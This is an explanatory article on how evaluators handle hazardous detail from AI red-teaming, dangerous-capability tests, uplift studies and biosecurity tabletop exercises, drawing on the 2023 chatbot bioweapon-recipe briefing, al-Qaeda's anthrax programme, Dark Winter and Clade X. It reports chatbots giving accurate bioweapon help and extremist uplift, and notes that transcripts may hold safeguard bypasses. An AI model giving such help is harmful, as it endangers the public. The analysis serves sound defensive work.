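# Handling hazardous scenario detail in red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

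## The exercises and the sensitive material they produce

Red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations are two ways to find out whether an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. In red-teaming, people act as adversaries to see what a system or a defence lets through. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Governments also run related exercises in which officials respond to an invented crisis. All of this work is defensive, but it produces written material, some of which could help a real attacker. The people in charge therefore have to decide how much hazardous detail to write down, who may read it, and what to tell everyone else.

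In an often-retold case from the spring of 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small sealed container to a briefing for US officials in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the White House. According to *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly. Casagrande said an AI chatbot had given him the recipe, which has not been published.

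Journalists' accounts of the episode differ. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) gives Casagrande the central role. *Biological weapons from AI?*, by the chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2024), reproduces a longer extract from Bloomberg's story, in which the chatbot was Anthropic's Claude and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology bought the materials, which were not infectious without further laboratory work. In the New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Dance reports that Esvelt himself questioned OpenAI's ChatGPT and packed the box, which a colleague then took to the meeting. Both accounts could be partly right, since there may have been more than one chatbot, but outsiders have no transcript to check them against. Chemjobber, who had no more access to the recipe than anyone else,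 didn't believe any of it, and argued that the props proved nothing and that a university library was probably a better source for a would-be attacker than a chatbot.

*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), prepared for a forum that Senator Chuck Schumer convened that December, offers "a high-level summary of what can be shared publicly". Casagrande's firm had written several dozen questions for Anthropic about the gaps in knowledge an attacker would have to fill to make a biological weapon. The team put each question to the models at least ten times, because a language model's answers to the same question vary. The models often made mistakes or made things up, but they answered almost all the questions accurately at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly always. The team also asked more than a dozen questions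 10,000 times, using versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, and those versions did significantly worse.

So a reader of the statement learns how the team tested and roughly what it found, but not what the questions were or what the experts accepted as an accurate answer, and the conclusion depends heavily on both. (The models date from 2023, so the figures are no guide to current systems.)

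### Four kinds of exercise

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which officials or experts decide how to respond to an invented crisis. Governments, think tanks and non-profits run them. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, by O'Prey and Teran, reports on an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, and the Munich Security Conference ran for senior leaders in February 2025. It involved a fictional pandemic with more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths, which an extremist group had started with the help of AI. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes an exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, hosted for members and staff of two House committees. It was set in 2027, with AI-backed attacks on American ports, railways and airports during a crisis over Taiwan, and the players had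 to choose which networks to defend first and judge the risk of escalation. Tabletop exercises help participants decide who does what and in which order, and find where existing plans fall short.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from an AI model, changing their approach as it responds. Developers commission it, as Anthropic did with Gryphon, to decide which safeguards need work and which kinds of request a model should learn to refuse. It is also the best method for finding risks that nobody had thought to test for.

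A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically, that lets evaluators compare models on the same test. Developers publish the results in model reports, also called system cards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists biological benchmarks from SecureBio, a research non-profit, and from the British government's AI institute. Benchmarks are quick and inexpensive to repeat, which makes them useful for deciding whether a new model has changed enough to need slower and more expensive tests.

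An uplift study is an experiment in which one group of people attempts a task with an AI model and another attempts it with ordinary tools such as internet search. The difference in their performance is the uplift. Research institutes such as RAND and developers such as OpenAI have run these studies, and the results bear on whether a model is safe to release and with what restrictions. Only this design could answer Chemjobber's point about libraries, since the other three include no comparison with a library.

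The boundaries are loose in practice. Gryphon's list of questions, repeated many times over, was red-teaming that looked a good deal like a benchmark.

Casagrande also described an early uplift study that RAND ran with Gryphon. Teams of similar experience planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The teams with the model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan but no differently on the scientific side. Few teams took part, and he called the result preliminary. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) summarised two small studies of mid-2023 models and reported that neither found a statistically significant improvement in planning. The difference might be due to sample size or to which part of a plan was scored,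 but an outsider would need to see the scoring to know.

Even a well-run test supports a narrower conclusion than its headline result suggests. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), which sets out the terms for a group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, warns that capability tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies do not measure biological risk directly. A low score helps to rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluators got the model to perform near its best. If a model refuses every harmful request, the safeguards worked in that configuration, but the underlying model may still have the knowledge. To draw conclusions about risk from a score, evaluators need a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. They also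 need evidence that the AI removes an obstacle to those steps or makes the resulting harm worse.

### What the exercises leave behind

Tabletop exercises have the most standardised documents. American planners draw on a common doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), from FEMA, the federal emergency agency. Players receive a situation manual. According to NACCHO, the association of US local health departments, it contains the background and the story that drives the discussion. During the exercise, organisers hand out injects, which are new pieces of information that move the scenario on. Afterwards, according to Missouri SEMA's *Situation Manual* template, evaluators combine their own guides, the players' feedback forms and the facilitators' notes into an after-action report, which describes the exercise and gives findings and recommendations.

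A set of planning instructions for tabletop exercises, *AP HSEEP TTX in a Box EDT Instructions*, tells organisers to summarise the scenario in the press release without identifying the threat, hazard or agent. The scenario itself appears in the facilitators' handbook and the players' manual. Some organisers restrict the manual too. The template for Massachusetts' *EDS Operations Tabletop Exercise Situation Manual* is headed "For Official Use Only".

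Tests of AI models produce a different set of documents, with more technical content. Across the two sets, eight kinds of document recur, and they vary a lot in what an attacker could gain from them.

| Document | Where it comes from | What it contains | How sensitive it tends to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Tabletops, some red-teaming | The invented attack and its consequences | Low if it covers consequences only; higher the more it explains how the attackers succeeded |
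| Injects | Tabletops | Updates for the players during the crisis | Usually low, unless they expose a real weakness in the response |
| Threat model | AI tests, some tabletops | The actor, the steps and the resources | High when complete, because it puts the steps in order and marks the obstacles |
| Test questions | Benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies | What the evaluators ask of a model or a person | Varies; a full set can reveal which gaps in knowledge matter most |
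| Answer keys | Benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies | Answers that experts have confirmed | High for hazardous topics |
| Transcripts | Red-teaming, uplift studies | Everything the tester typed and the model replied | High; they can contain both harmful answers and working ways around safeguards |
| Scores | Benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies | Results in numbers | Usually low; higher if they single out a capable model with weak safeguards |
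| Final report | All four | Findings, limits and recommendations | Depends on how much it takes from the rest |

Expert checking makes a document more sensitive. A raw chatbot answer in 2023 mixed accurate information with invention, and a novice could not easily tell which was which. Gryphon's reviewers could, because they had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology. When such experts mark a transcript, they remove part of the protection that the model's unreliability gave.

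Developers cannot easily avoid producing this material, because they need descriptions of dangerous scenarios to train models against them. Gryphon also held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to work out which misuse scenarios deserved the highest priority, so that Anthropic could train its models not to assist with them. One scenario on the resulting list was a model reconstructing information redacted from a sensitive scientific document, so blacking out passages may not be enough to make these files safe to publish.

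### Why detail is both useful and dangerous

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false chatbot output, so the 2023 recipe qualifies only if it was correct, which outsiders don't know. Bostrom also left open how such harms compare with the benefits of information, so classifying a document as an information hazard isn't enough to decide whether to withhold it.

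Biologists use a related term, dual-use research of concern, for life-sciences research that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat, with broad consequences, to public health and safety. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues want AI evaluators to build on biologists' experience of using recommendations about such research to judge which experiments to worry about and what to share publicly.

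The detail that makes a finding credible and lets defenders act on it is often the same detail that would help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* lists public trust and the ability of other researchers to replicate and compare studies as benefits of disclosure. It lists information hazards and attention hazards as risks. An attention hazard is the risk that public concern about a possible attack draws an attacker's notice to it. If Casagrande had published the full conversation, chemists and virologists could have judged the recipe within days, but anyone else with the training to use it would have had it too.

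The conflict is narrower than the Casagrande case suggests. A large controlled comparison would have helped answer the objection that a library serves an attacker just as well, whereas printing the recipe would not. The comparison's size, design and overall result can be published without revealing any of the recipe. Casagrande himself called the lack of such comparisons a major shortcoming of the work so far. The conflict is hardest to avoid when the claim is about technical content, such as whether a model's answers were accurate or whether a set of questions tests the steps that actually stop people.

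Evaluation reports sometimes omit details that are not hazardous. NTI observes that a model can score differently with its reasoning effort set to "high" than to "max", and that evaluators do not always report the setting. Disclosing it would not help an attacker. When a report omits both the setting and the test questions, readers can't tell whether the evaluators were being cautious or careless.

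Secrecy also limits what specialists can learn from each other. NTI's working group exists partly because findings about the same model can look inconsistent when evaluators use different methods. Yet its members may discuss only lawfully public information, and must not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, biological protocols or unpublished test content. Within the group, they can therefore compare published methods but not the tests themselves. Hersman and Nelson see a similar gap between companies, which lack classified intelligence about who is likely to attack and how, and governments, which lack the companies' knowledge of their models and of suspicious users.

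Decisions about this material come in a fairly regular order. During design, the organisers choose how much real technical content a scenario or test needs. While the exercise runs, they choose what to record. A reviewer then judges how the results could be misused, and the organisers publish whatever passes. They may share part of the remainder, under restrictions, with trusted parties such as government bodies, other evaluators or individual experts. Finally, they store the transcripts, answer keys and threat models that were neither published nor shared.

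## How written detail can help an attacker

An exercise document can help an attacker in at least five ways. It may supply a technical fact they lacked or an idea they had not thought of. It may draw their attention to a method they had ignored, combine scattered public facts into a plan, or identify a weakness in an AI model or a defence. Reviewers need to check for each of these, because a passage that is safe in one respect can be dangerous in another.

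The most familiar risk is that written detail can supply facts an attacker lacks. In an Effective Altruism Forum post about biological information hazards, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish argue that a lack of technical knowledge has historically limited weapons programmes, particularly those of terrorists and poorly funded groups. In tests of AI models, such facts are mostly in the answer keys and transcripts, while tabletop scenarios rarely need them.

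A new idea can be enough for an attacker who can work out the details alone. Crawford and colleagues think biosecurity researchers probably outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often better educated, so they are likely to come up with more ideas. Researchers write those ideas down in scenarios and threat models, and transcripts of open-ended red-teaming contain others that nobody planned. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) advises people on an introductory course to discuss well-known historical cases instead of brainstorming new ways of causing harm.

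Drawing attention to a kind of attack can do harm even without new technical content. From a press release or the summary of a final report, the documents reviewers worry about least, a reader can learn that officials fear a certain kind of attack or think it would be easy. Trying to keep information secret at a late stage can have the same effect, because attackers can learn what experts consider dangerous from a public dispute over whether to release it.

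Even if every fact in a threat model comes from a public source, the selection and ordering of those facts may be new and can help an attacker. Reviewers can easily miss this risk when they check a document line by line. A complete set of test questions carries some of the same risk.

Weaknesses in defences appear in after-action reports and sometimes in injects, while weaknesses in models appear in transcripts and, less obviously, in scores. In July 2026, DW reported on a benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, whose researchers sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 AI models and got usable information in response to 32% of the requests. That percentage is of little use to an attacker, but a ranking of the models by how often they complied would suggest which to try first. Publishing a weakness makes most sense when someone can fix it quickly. Bakerlee and Alexanian point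 out that software developers can usually patch a flaw with some effort, while closing a gap in biological defences is often vastly harder.

### What a release adds

Whether any of this leads to harm depends on how much more an attacker can do with the document than without it. For one attacker, the added risk is

$$(p_1 - p_0) \times H$$

where $p_1$ is the chance that they succeed if the document is public, $p_0$ is the chance if it isn't, and $H$ is the harm they would cause. The total is the sum over everyone who might try. Nobody can fill in these numbers with any precision, but the formula makes clear that a frightening subject (a large $H$) is not enough to justify withholding something. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the same, withholding prevents nothing.

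How much a written detail helps an attacker depends on whether it is new, how easily people could get it elsewhere, and whether the reader has the skill to use it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) gives several rules of thumb for judging this. Information is more likely to be high-risk if it adds significantly to what is already widely available. If an attack needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to release, and any one piece matters less when many others are still unknown. Information that can substitute for something else an attacker lacks, such as money or equipment, may be especially dangerous.

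How much a technical document helps an attacker depends on the attacker's skill. A complete novice may be unable to use it, and a well-funded state programme may already know what is in it, so the largest gains can go to people in between. Lewis and colleagues argue that defenders can share easily discovered hazards widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably know them already or will soon find them. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy insight is risky, since many of them would never have found it alone.

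Suppose an uplift study finds that an AI model helped people get past one difficult step of a harmful task. The organisers could describe the finding at three levels of detail.

- They publish only the size of the effect: how many people took part, and how often each group completed the step. This adds almost nothing technical for anyone. It may attract attention, because it suggests that a chatbot is worth trying.
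- They also name the step, and explain what made it difficult and what sort of help worked. A novice still can't do much with this. A trained person who was stuck learns where to direct their effort, and gains a lot if the evaluators discovered the obstacle themselves, or very little if it is in every textbook.
- They publish the transcripts with the experts' marks. The trained person now has the missing fact, with the model's mistakes identified. Less skilled people may gain too, because checking the answers was the part they could not do.

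Bakerlee and Alexanian are comfortable saying that some suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders poorly, but would treat a list of those suppliers as an information hazard. They also don't object to mentioning a hypothetical virus with a 99% fatality rate, as long as nobody speculates about its biology. In each case the general statement is enough to make a public case for better defences, though a regulator might well need the list of suppliers.

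Lewis and colleagues advise reviewers to consider both how hazardous a piece of information is now and how hazardous it will become. Crawford and colleagues give the example of the smallpox genome, which scientists published before advances in DNA synthesis made it more useful to an attacker.

Releasing information early can increase risk even if someone else would soon discover it. Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of the catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years and would become widely known in ten years anyway. Releasing it now lengthens the period of exposure from 20 years to 30. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the design's contribution rises from 5% to 7.5% of the original total. They describe the increase as 2.5 percentage points, which is correct only as a share of the existing risk. If the overall chance of a catastrophe were 10%,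 it would rise to 10.25%. They acknowledge that the example is contrived, and it also leaves out what defenders might do with ten years' notice.

### Do chatbots make public facts harmless to repeat?

Capable chatbots make information easier to get. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that mass-casualty attacks have historically been limited more by a lack of capability than by a lack of motivation, and reports warnings that AI models are beginning to supply the missing capability. If a model will explain a textbook fact to anyone who asks, printing the same fact in an evaluation report gives an attacker almost no extra help.

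For a single, well-known fact this argument is mostly right. Still, about two-thirds of the requests in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark did not produce usable information. Developers can also tighten a model's safeguards, whereas nobody can withdraw a report once people have copied it. (Openly released models are an exception. Tech Against Terrorism warns that free tools can strip out their safety controls and that nobody can recall them.)

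The argument is much weaker for new ideas. A model might come up with the same idea independently, but it can't repeat one that hasn't been published. Once the idea is published, chatbots can find it and explain it to people who would not have understood the original paper, so they probably increase the harm from publication. Bakerlee and Alexanian similarly think that it is generally safe to discuss what people can learn from language models about classic biological weapons, but that information about models' ability to come up with novel ones could be hazardous.

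Assembled plans are somewhere in between. A chatbot can collect and arrange public facts, but a published threat model has also been checked by specialists, and a user without expertise cannot do that check. The check will help an attacker less as models become more reliable, so this advantage may not last. More reliable models also make partial disclosure riskier, because they can fill in more of the missing detail.

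### The al-Qaeda anthrax programme

Writers on information hazards often cite al-Qaeda's attempt to make an anthrax weapon but draw different lessons from it. Much of the evidence comes from two computers that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan. According to the Taipei Times (2002), a US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used a computer that the Journal bought there.

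Pita and Gunaratna (2009), in *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, quote a message dated 15 April 1999 that Cullison published. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, told the head of al-Qa`ida's Military Committee about a book he had been reading. He wrote of the weapons it described that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", through frequent warnings that they were simple to make. He attached a list of other books and articles to obtain, and stressed that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. The two men started the programme that May with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

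In the RAND working paper *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) use al-Qaeda's anthrax programme as a warning about unrestricted publication. They write that Zawahiri started the programme in 2001 and replicated methods from scientific journals, and that al-Qaeda, guided entirely by this open literature, put together a rudimentary high-containment laboratory and began growing anthrax bacteria.

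Pita and Gunaratna, whom they cite, do not support most of that. They date the start to 1999, and they describe Zawahiri asking for the articles, not anyone replicating the methods in them. The only high-containment laboratory they mention is one in Europe that the group's first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist, reported visiting. He failed to obtain a dangerous strain, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion forced the group to abandon it.

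The evidence supports a more modest version of RAND's interpretation. Published books and papers gave Zawahiri reasons to want these weapons and pointed him to further sources. They don't appear to have given him a working method, and his preference for hiring a specialist suggests that he didn't expect reading to be enough.

Warnings about a weapon can also draw attackers' attention to it. Leitenberg (2006), a biological weapons analyst, quoted Zawahiri's sentence in the Los Angeles Times and argued that hype about bioterrorism was "almost certainly the single major factor" in provoking terrorists' interest. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the warning Zawahiri had in mind may have come from William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and described what the same amount of anthrax could do to Washington. Lewis and colleagues also cite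 the al-Qaeda case, along with an older one in which Japan concluded from the Geneva Protocol's ban on biological weapons that Western powers thought them useful.

Other accounts give different origins for al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced it to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to a long-standing ambition, which bin Laden called a religious duty. Pita and Gunaratna add that when al-Qaeda formalised its organisation in the early 1990s, it included a committee for such weapons.

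These accounts are compatible with a narrow reading of the message. Zawahiri was explaining how the group came to notice particular weapons, not why it wanted to kill large numbers of people. The message is fairly good evidence that public warnings directed the group's existing ambition towards biological weapons, but weak evidence that they created that ambition. One man's message also can't support Leitenberg's claim about terrorist groups in general.

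Sources also disagree about how close the programme came to success. Harvard's Belfer Center calls it "sophisticated", which is hard to reconcile with its initial budget or the first recruit's failure. But a US government commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first thought.

By Zawahiri's account, the claim that the weapons were simple to make caught his attention. In a press release about an exercise, a remark about how easy an attack would be may therefore be riskier than a description of its consequences, though exaggerated consequences could also attract interest. In a review of Leitenberg's work, Pearson reports Leitenberg's complaint that the damage estimates in recent planning exercises reflected only the most extreme and least likely outcomes.

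There appears to be no public case in which a report from a tabletop exercise, a red-teaming project or a capability evaluation helped an attacker. Tech Against Terrorism has logged over 30 publicly known cases in which AI tools gave practical help with terrorist, extremist or mass violence, but those cases involve people using the models rather than reading evaluations of them. The absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because investigators rarely publish what an attacker had read. Al-Qaeda's reading list became public because a reporter happened to buy computers that contained it. Evaluators have also withheld much of their most hazardous material, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence about what would happen if they published it.

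### Openness and secrecy are not a single scale

Arguments about such cases often become arguments about openness. According to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), a 1982 committee considered the wide dissemination of physics research and preferred security through open scientific achievement to security by secrecy, even where nuclear weapons were concerned.

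Lewis and colleagues think this framing is a mistake. Biological information does not divide neatly into the safe and the hazardous, because much of it is useful for both defence and attack, and new results usually build on older ones that are already public. The right degree of disclosure also depends on who might use the information, not only on the information itself. Both openness and secrecy can backfire, so greater secrecy does not always improve safety.

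In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, called toxin H. They believed that existing antitoxins did not work against it, so they got the journal's permission to publish without the genetic sequence. This precaution also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the earlier findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to find out that the toxin was less dangerous than it seemed.

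In other cases, any choice about how much to disclose helps some threat. In 2011, two research teams reported experiments suggesting that H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Publishing the details might help someone cause a pandemic, but withholding them might leave public health agencies less able to recognise a natural strain that was evolving in the same way. Lewis and colleagues count nature as one of the "bad actors" here, and no level of openness disadvantages both nature and a human attacker.

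Lewis and colleagues propose that publishers aim for the largest difference between what defenders gain and what attackers gain. Publishers can then choose who sees the information and what to emphasise, as well as how much to release. For example, an organisation might verify who gets access, or publish a finding without pointing out how someone could misuse it. Atanda and colleagues cite Lewis and colleagues for the "openness/secrecy axis" but still describe the main challenge as striking a balance along it. Their framework does allow a project to go ahead with limits on publishing its methods or data, so the two approaches are closer in practice than in theory.

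The difference still matters for an evaluation. Under Lewis and colleagues' approach, a reviewer could share the overall result with everyone and the prompt that got past the safeguards only with the developer who can fix them, whereas a reviewer who thinks in terms of one scale will ask how much of the transcript to publish. Their approach depends on the restricted material staying restricted and on having some idea of who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues concede that obscurity in particular has costs and may not keep working as biology becomes more accessible.

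### When several groups hold the same finding

Several evaluators often test the same models, so more than one group may hold the same dangerous finding. Suppose that ten groups hold it, that none of them should publish it, and that each has an independent 5% chance of doing so anyway. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 25 groups, it would be about 72%.

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several well-meaning parties can act alone. The outcome then depends on whichever party is most optimistic about acting, and the chance of a mistake grows with the number of parties. Bakerlee and Alexanian note that even if twenty-four people who discover a hazard keep quiet, the twenty-fifth can still spread it irreversibly. Crawford and colleagues describe a real case involving an action rather than a publication. New Zealand's government rejected an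 application to use a rabbit disease for pest control, but the disease began to spread in 1997 anyway. The authorities believe farmers brought it in and released it.

The 40% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same guidance and reason the same way, they will all publish or all hold back, and the chance of publication is 5%. If independent decisions and identical reasoning are equally likely, the chance is about 23%. The chance is highest, at 50%, if no two groups ever make the mistake at the same time, but that is less likely.

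Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend consulting others before acting. Suppose each group publishes only if an outside reviewer agrees, and the reviewer also has an independent 5% chance of wrongly agreeing. Each group's chance of publishing by mistake falls to 0.25%, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so falls to about 2.5%.

But if every reviewer shares the blind spot of the group that asked, the figure stays at 40%. A group looking for a second opinion should therefore prefer a reviewer with different training and incentives, even though similar thinking among the groups that hold a finding makes an accidental release less likely. A reviewer who can stop a mistaken publication can also stop one that would have helped defenders, a drawback these numbers leave out.

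## How much technical detail goes into a simulated biological attack

Organisers of a tabletop exercise can avoid many of these problems by never writing the hazardous detail down. They are freer to leave it out than people who test AI models, because an exercise tests officials' decisions and nobody has to judge whether a recipe would work.

### Working backwards from the decisions

Organisers can build a scenario by first picking the decisions they want to test, then choosing events that force the players to make them, and only then adding the technical facts the players need. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, illustrates this approach. The players acted as members of the National Security Council, which advises the president. In the final script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), the president receives a memo listing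 four decisions before anyone has briefed the council on the disease. The table matches each decision with an event that prompts it and some of the facts the organisers supplied.

| Decision | Event that forces it | Facts the players received |
|---|---|---|
| Who should get the vaccine first? | 20 confirmed cases in Oklahoma City and 30 suspected cases across three states | 12 million doses in stock, no new deliveries until 2004, and how soon after exposure vaccination works |
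| Should troops still go to the Middle East? | Iraqi forces take up offensive positions near Kuwait | The size, speed and risk of each possible deployment |
| What should the government tell its allies? | The outbreak could spread abroad | The source is unknown, and 14 countries report having some vaccine |
| What should it tell the public? | Local television is already covering the story | How the disease spreads, that at least 30% of patients die, and that there is no treatment |

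Most of these facts concern consequences. A minister can use case counts to predict how quickly hospitals will fill. The transmission rate, the average number of people each patient infects, helps her judge whether isolating patients could stop the outbreak or only slow it. She can use the incubation period to work out how long she must wait to see whether a measure has worked. She doesn't need to know how somebody made the agent for any of this. Two viruses that spread and kill at the same rates put the same strain on hospitals, even if one came from a laboratory and the other from a farm.

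The origin of an outbreak is a partial exception, because a deliberate release could be followed by another or by retaliation. But the minister needs to know how confident the investigators are, and an exercise can state that in a sentence. In Clade X, a 2018 exercise run by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about an invented virus, the players learned only at their second meeting, set six weeks after the first illness, that someone might have engineered it. By then, according to the *Clade X exercise presentation slides*, the fictional president had suspended travel from two countries and decided against sending medical aid to one of them.

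Other organisers also use uncertainty about origin to create hard choices. In a February 2020 exercise by NTI, laboratories established that an influenza virus was engineered, but its creators' identity and intent stayed unknown. Another NTI exercise concerned plague in an invented country, Vestia, whose prime minister asked the United Nations to investigate when an attack was only suspected. Cameron, Katz and colleagues report in *A Spreading Plague* that the players disagreed about how much attention and money to devote to finding the perpetrators. A full account of the attackers' work would have spoiled that discussion, so leaving it out made this scenario both safer and better.

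A scenario can keep the same technical premise when the decisions its players face change. CSIS's *Clade X pandemic simulation exercise* describes a later version for a commission whose players included members of Congress. The organisers kept the virus and the fringe group behind it, and adapted the rest to the commission.

### Dark Winter and Clade X

Dark Winter and Clade X came from overlapping teams at Johns Hopkins but set their technical detail in different ways. Dark Winter, the earlier exercise, simulated three council meetings at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001, according to the organisers' page, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. Former senior officials played most of the roles, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. In the scenario, smallpox spread to 25 states and 15 other countries in 13 days. CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack,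 vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) reports that near the end there were about 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the United States was running out of vaccine.

Because the designers chose a real disease, they could take its symptoms, fatality rate and vaccine from the historical record instead of inventing them. Critics could also check their work. One critic was Milton Leitenberg, the analyst who blamed hype for terrorists' interest in these weapons. According to Carnegie Endowment's (2006) account of his monograph, he objected that each patient in the exercise infected ten others, when the historical average was three. Mitigation Journal (2006), a blog on emergency response, quotes the designers' reply that a lower rate would have been "unreasonably optimistic" and even irresponsible, because few people were still immune and doctors would probably diagnose the disease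 late.

The two sides also disagree about the history. The briefing in the script told players that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, well above both Leitenberg's average and the rate the designers used. The choice matters a great deal. If nothing slows the outbreak, a rate of ten produces 100 new cases from each original case after two rounds of infection, while a rate of three produces nine. An attacker learns almost nothing from this figure, but it goes a long way towards deciding how soon the vaccine runs out. (The organisers' page now describes the inputs to the exercise's modelling as fictional, which is hard to square with the designers' original defence of the rate as a responsible planning assumption.)

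The organisers of Clade X, an exercise held on 15 May 2018, invented a parainfluenza virus that was moderately contagious and moderately lethal. The first cases appeared in Frankfurt and Caracas, and no drug or vaccine worked against the virus. The exercise consisted of four meetings built around ten policy questions, and players received information through news clips, staff briefings and updates from their agencies (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2022). The exercise page, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X*, lists ten players, an invited audience of nearly 150 and a livestream on Facebook, so anything on a slide was public immediately.

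Inventing an agent reduces the hazard only if the designers describe only its effects. Dark Winter used the smallpox virus, so its designers had to explain only how someone might have obtained it, and they called illicit diversion "plausible". Clade X's designers had to make a virus that did not exist seem possible, which can take more technical reasoning. The Clade X page lists 22 fact sheets, on subjects such as quarantine, ventilators and trade with Germany, and a separate background paper on the assumptions behind the virus's engineering.

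An invented agent is also harder to criticise. The virus in Clade X has no historical transmission rate to look up, so players have to rely on the organisers' judgement and candour. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security does acknowledge in its description of the Clade X model that real outbreaks tend to slow as people change their behaviour.

Local exercises often need a real disease, because a health department that wants to know whether it can hand out the drugs in its stockpile needs a disease that those drugs treat. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* lists plague, anthrax, smallpox, botulism and pandemic influenza among the subjects of local exercises, along with hypothetical or novel agents.

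### The NTI and Munich exercise

In the February 2025 exercise that NTI ran with the Munich Security Conference, by contrast, the most important decisions were about how to stop people misusing AI, so the players needed to know something about the attackers' tools as well as the outbreak.

O'Prey and Teran list 14 participants from government, industry, universities and think tanks, including the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute, the chief executive of the biotechnology company Twist Bioscience, and the chair of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Several of them could have followed a technical briefing that most ministers would not have understood.

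The scenario had three parts, which the organisers called moves. By 15 July 2026 an unusual enterovirus had caused 54,712 cases and 821 deaths in 13 countries. By 12 August there were 363,333 cases and 9,715 deaths, and investigators had identified an extremist group in the fictional country of Ankovia as the attackers. The last move was set a year later, with almost 857 million cases and just over 60 million deaths.

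Deaths rose from 1.5% of cases in the first move to 7% in the last. Part of the increase is because deaths lag behind cases in a growing outbreak. The epidemiological model in the report's appendix suggests that a ventilator shortage was another cause. In the model, one infected person in ten needs a ventilator for 28 days. About 1.5% of infected people would die if everyone who reached hospital got one, and 10% would die if nobody did. The model assumes about 658,000 ventilators worldwide, but roughly 86 million people had fallen severely ill by the final move.

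The appendix also explains why other measures don't prevent the disaster. Each patient initially infects 2.4 people on average. Social distancing and masks cut that by 40% after 30 days, to about 1.4, so the outbreak slows but keeps growing. A vaccine arrives on day 400, but at 4 million doses a day it would take more than five years to reach everyone. A health minister could use these figures to argue for more ventilators or faster vaccine production without learning anything about how the group made the virus.

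The published scenario is much less specific about AI. Investigators searching the group's compound confirm that the group used biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to make predictions or propose designs. The report describes three kinds of tool by their general function and lists peaceful uses for each. It doesn't name any product the group used or give a working procedure. The group included trained microbiologists and virologists, and the report doesn't separate what the tools contributed from what the group could have done without them.

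O'Prey and Teran do not say why they left this out. Safety is an obvious possible reason, but they were also writing for policymakers, who would not have needed a procedure. The players may have heard more detail than the report includes. In the first move, they discussed how someone might have used design tools to engineer the virus, but the report mentions only the topic.

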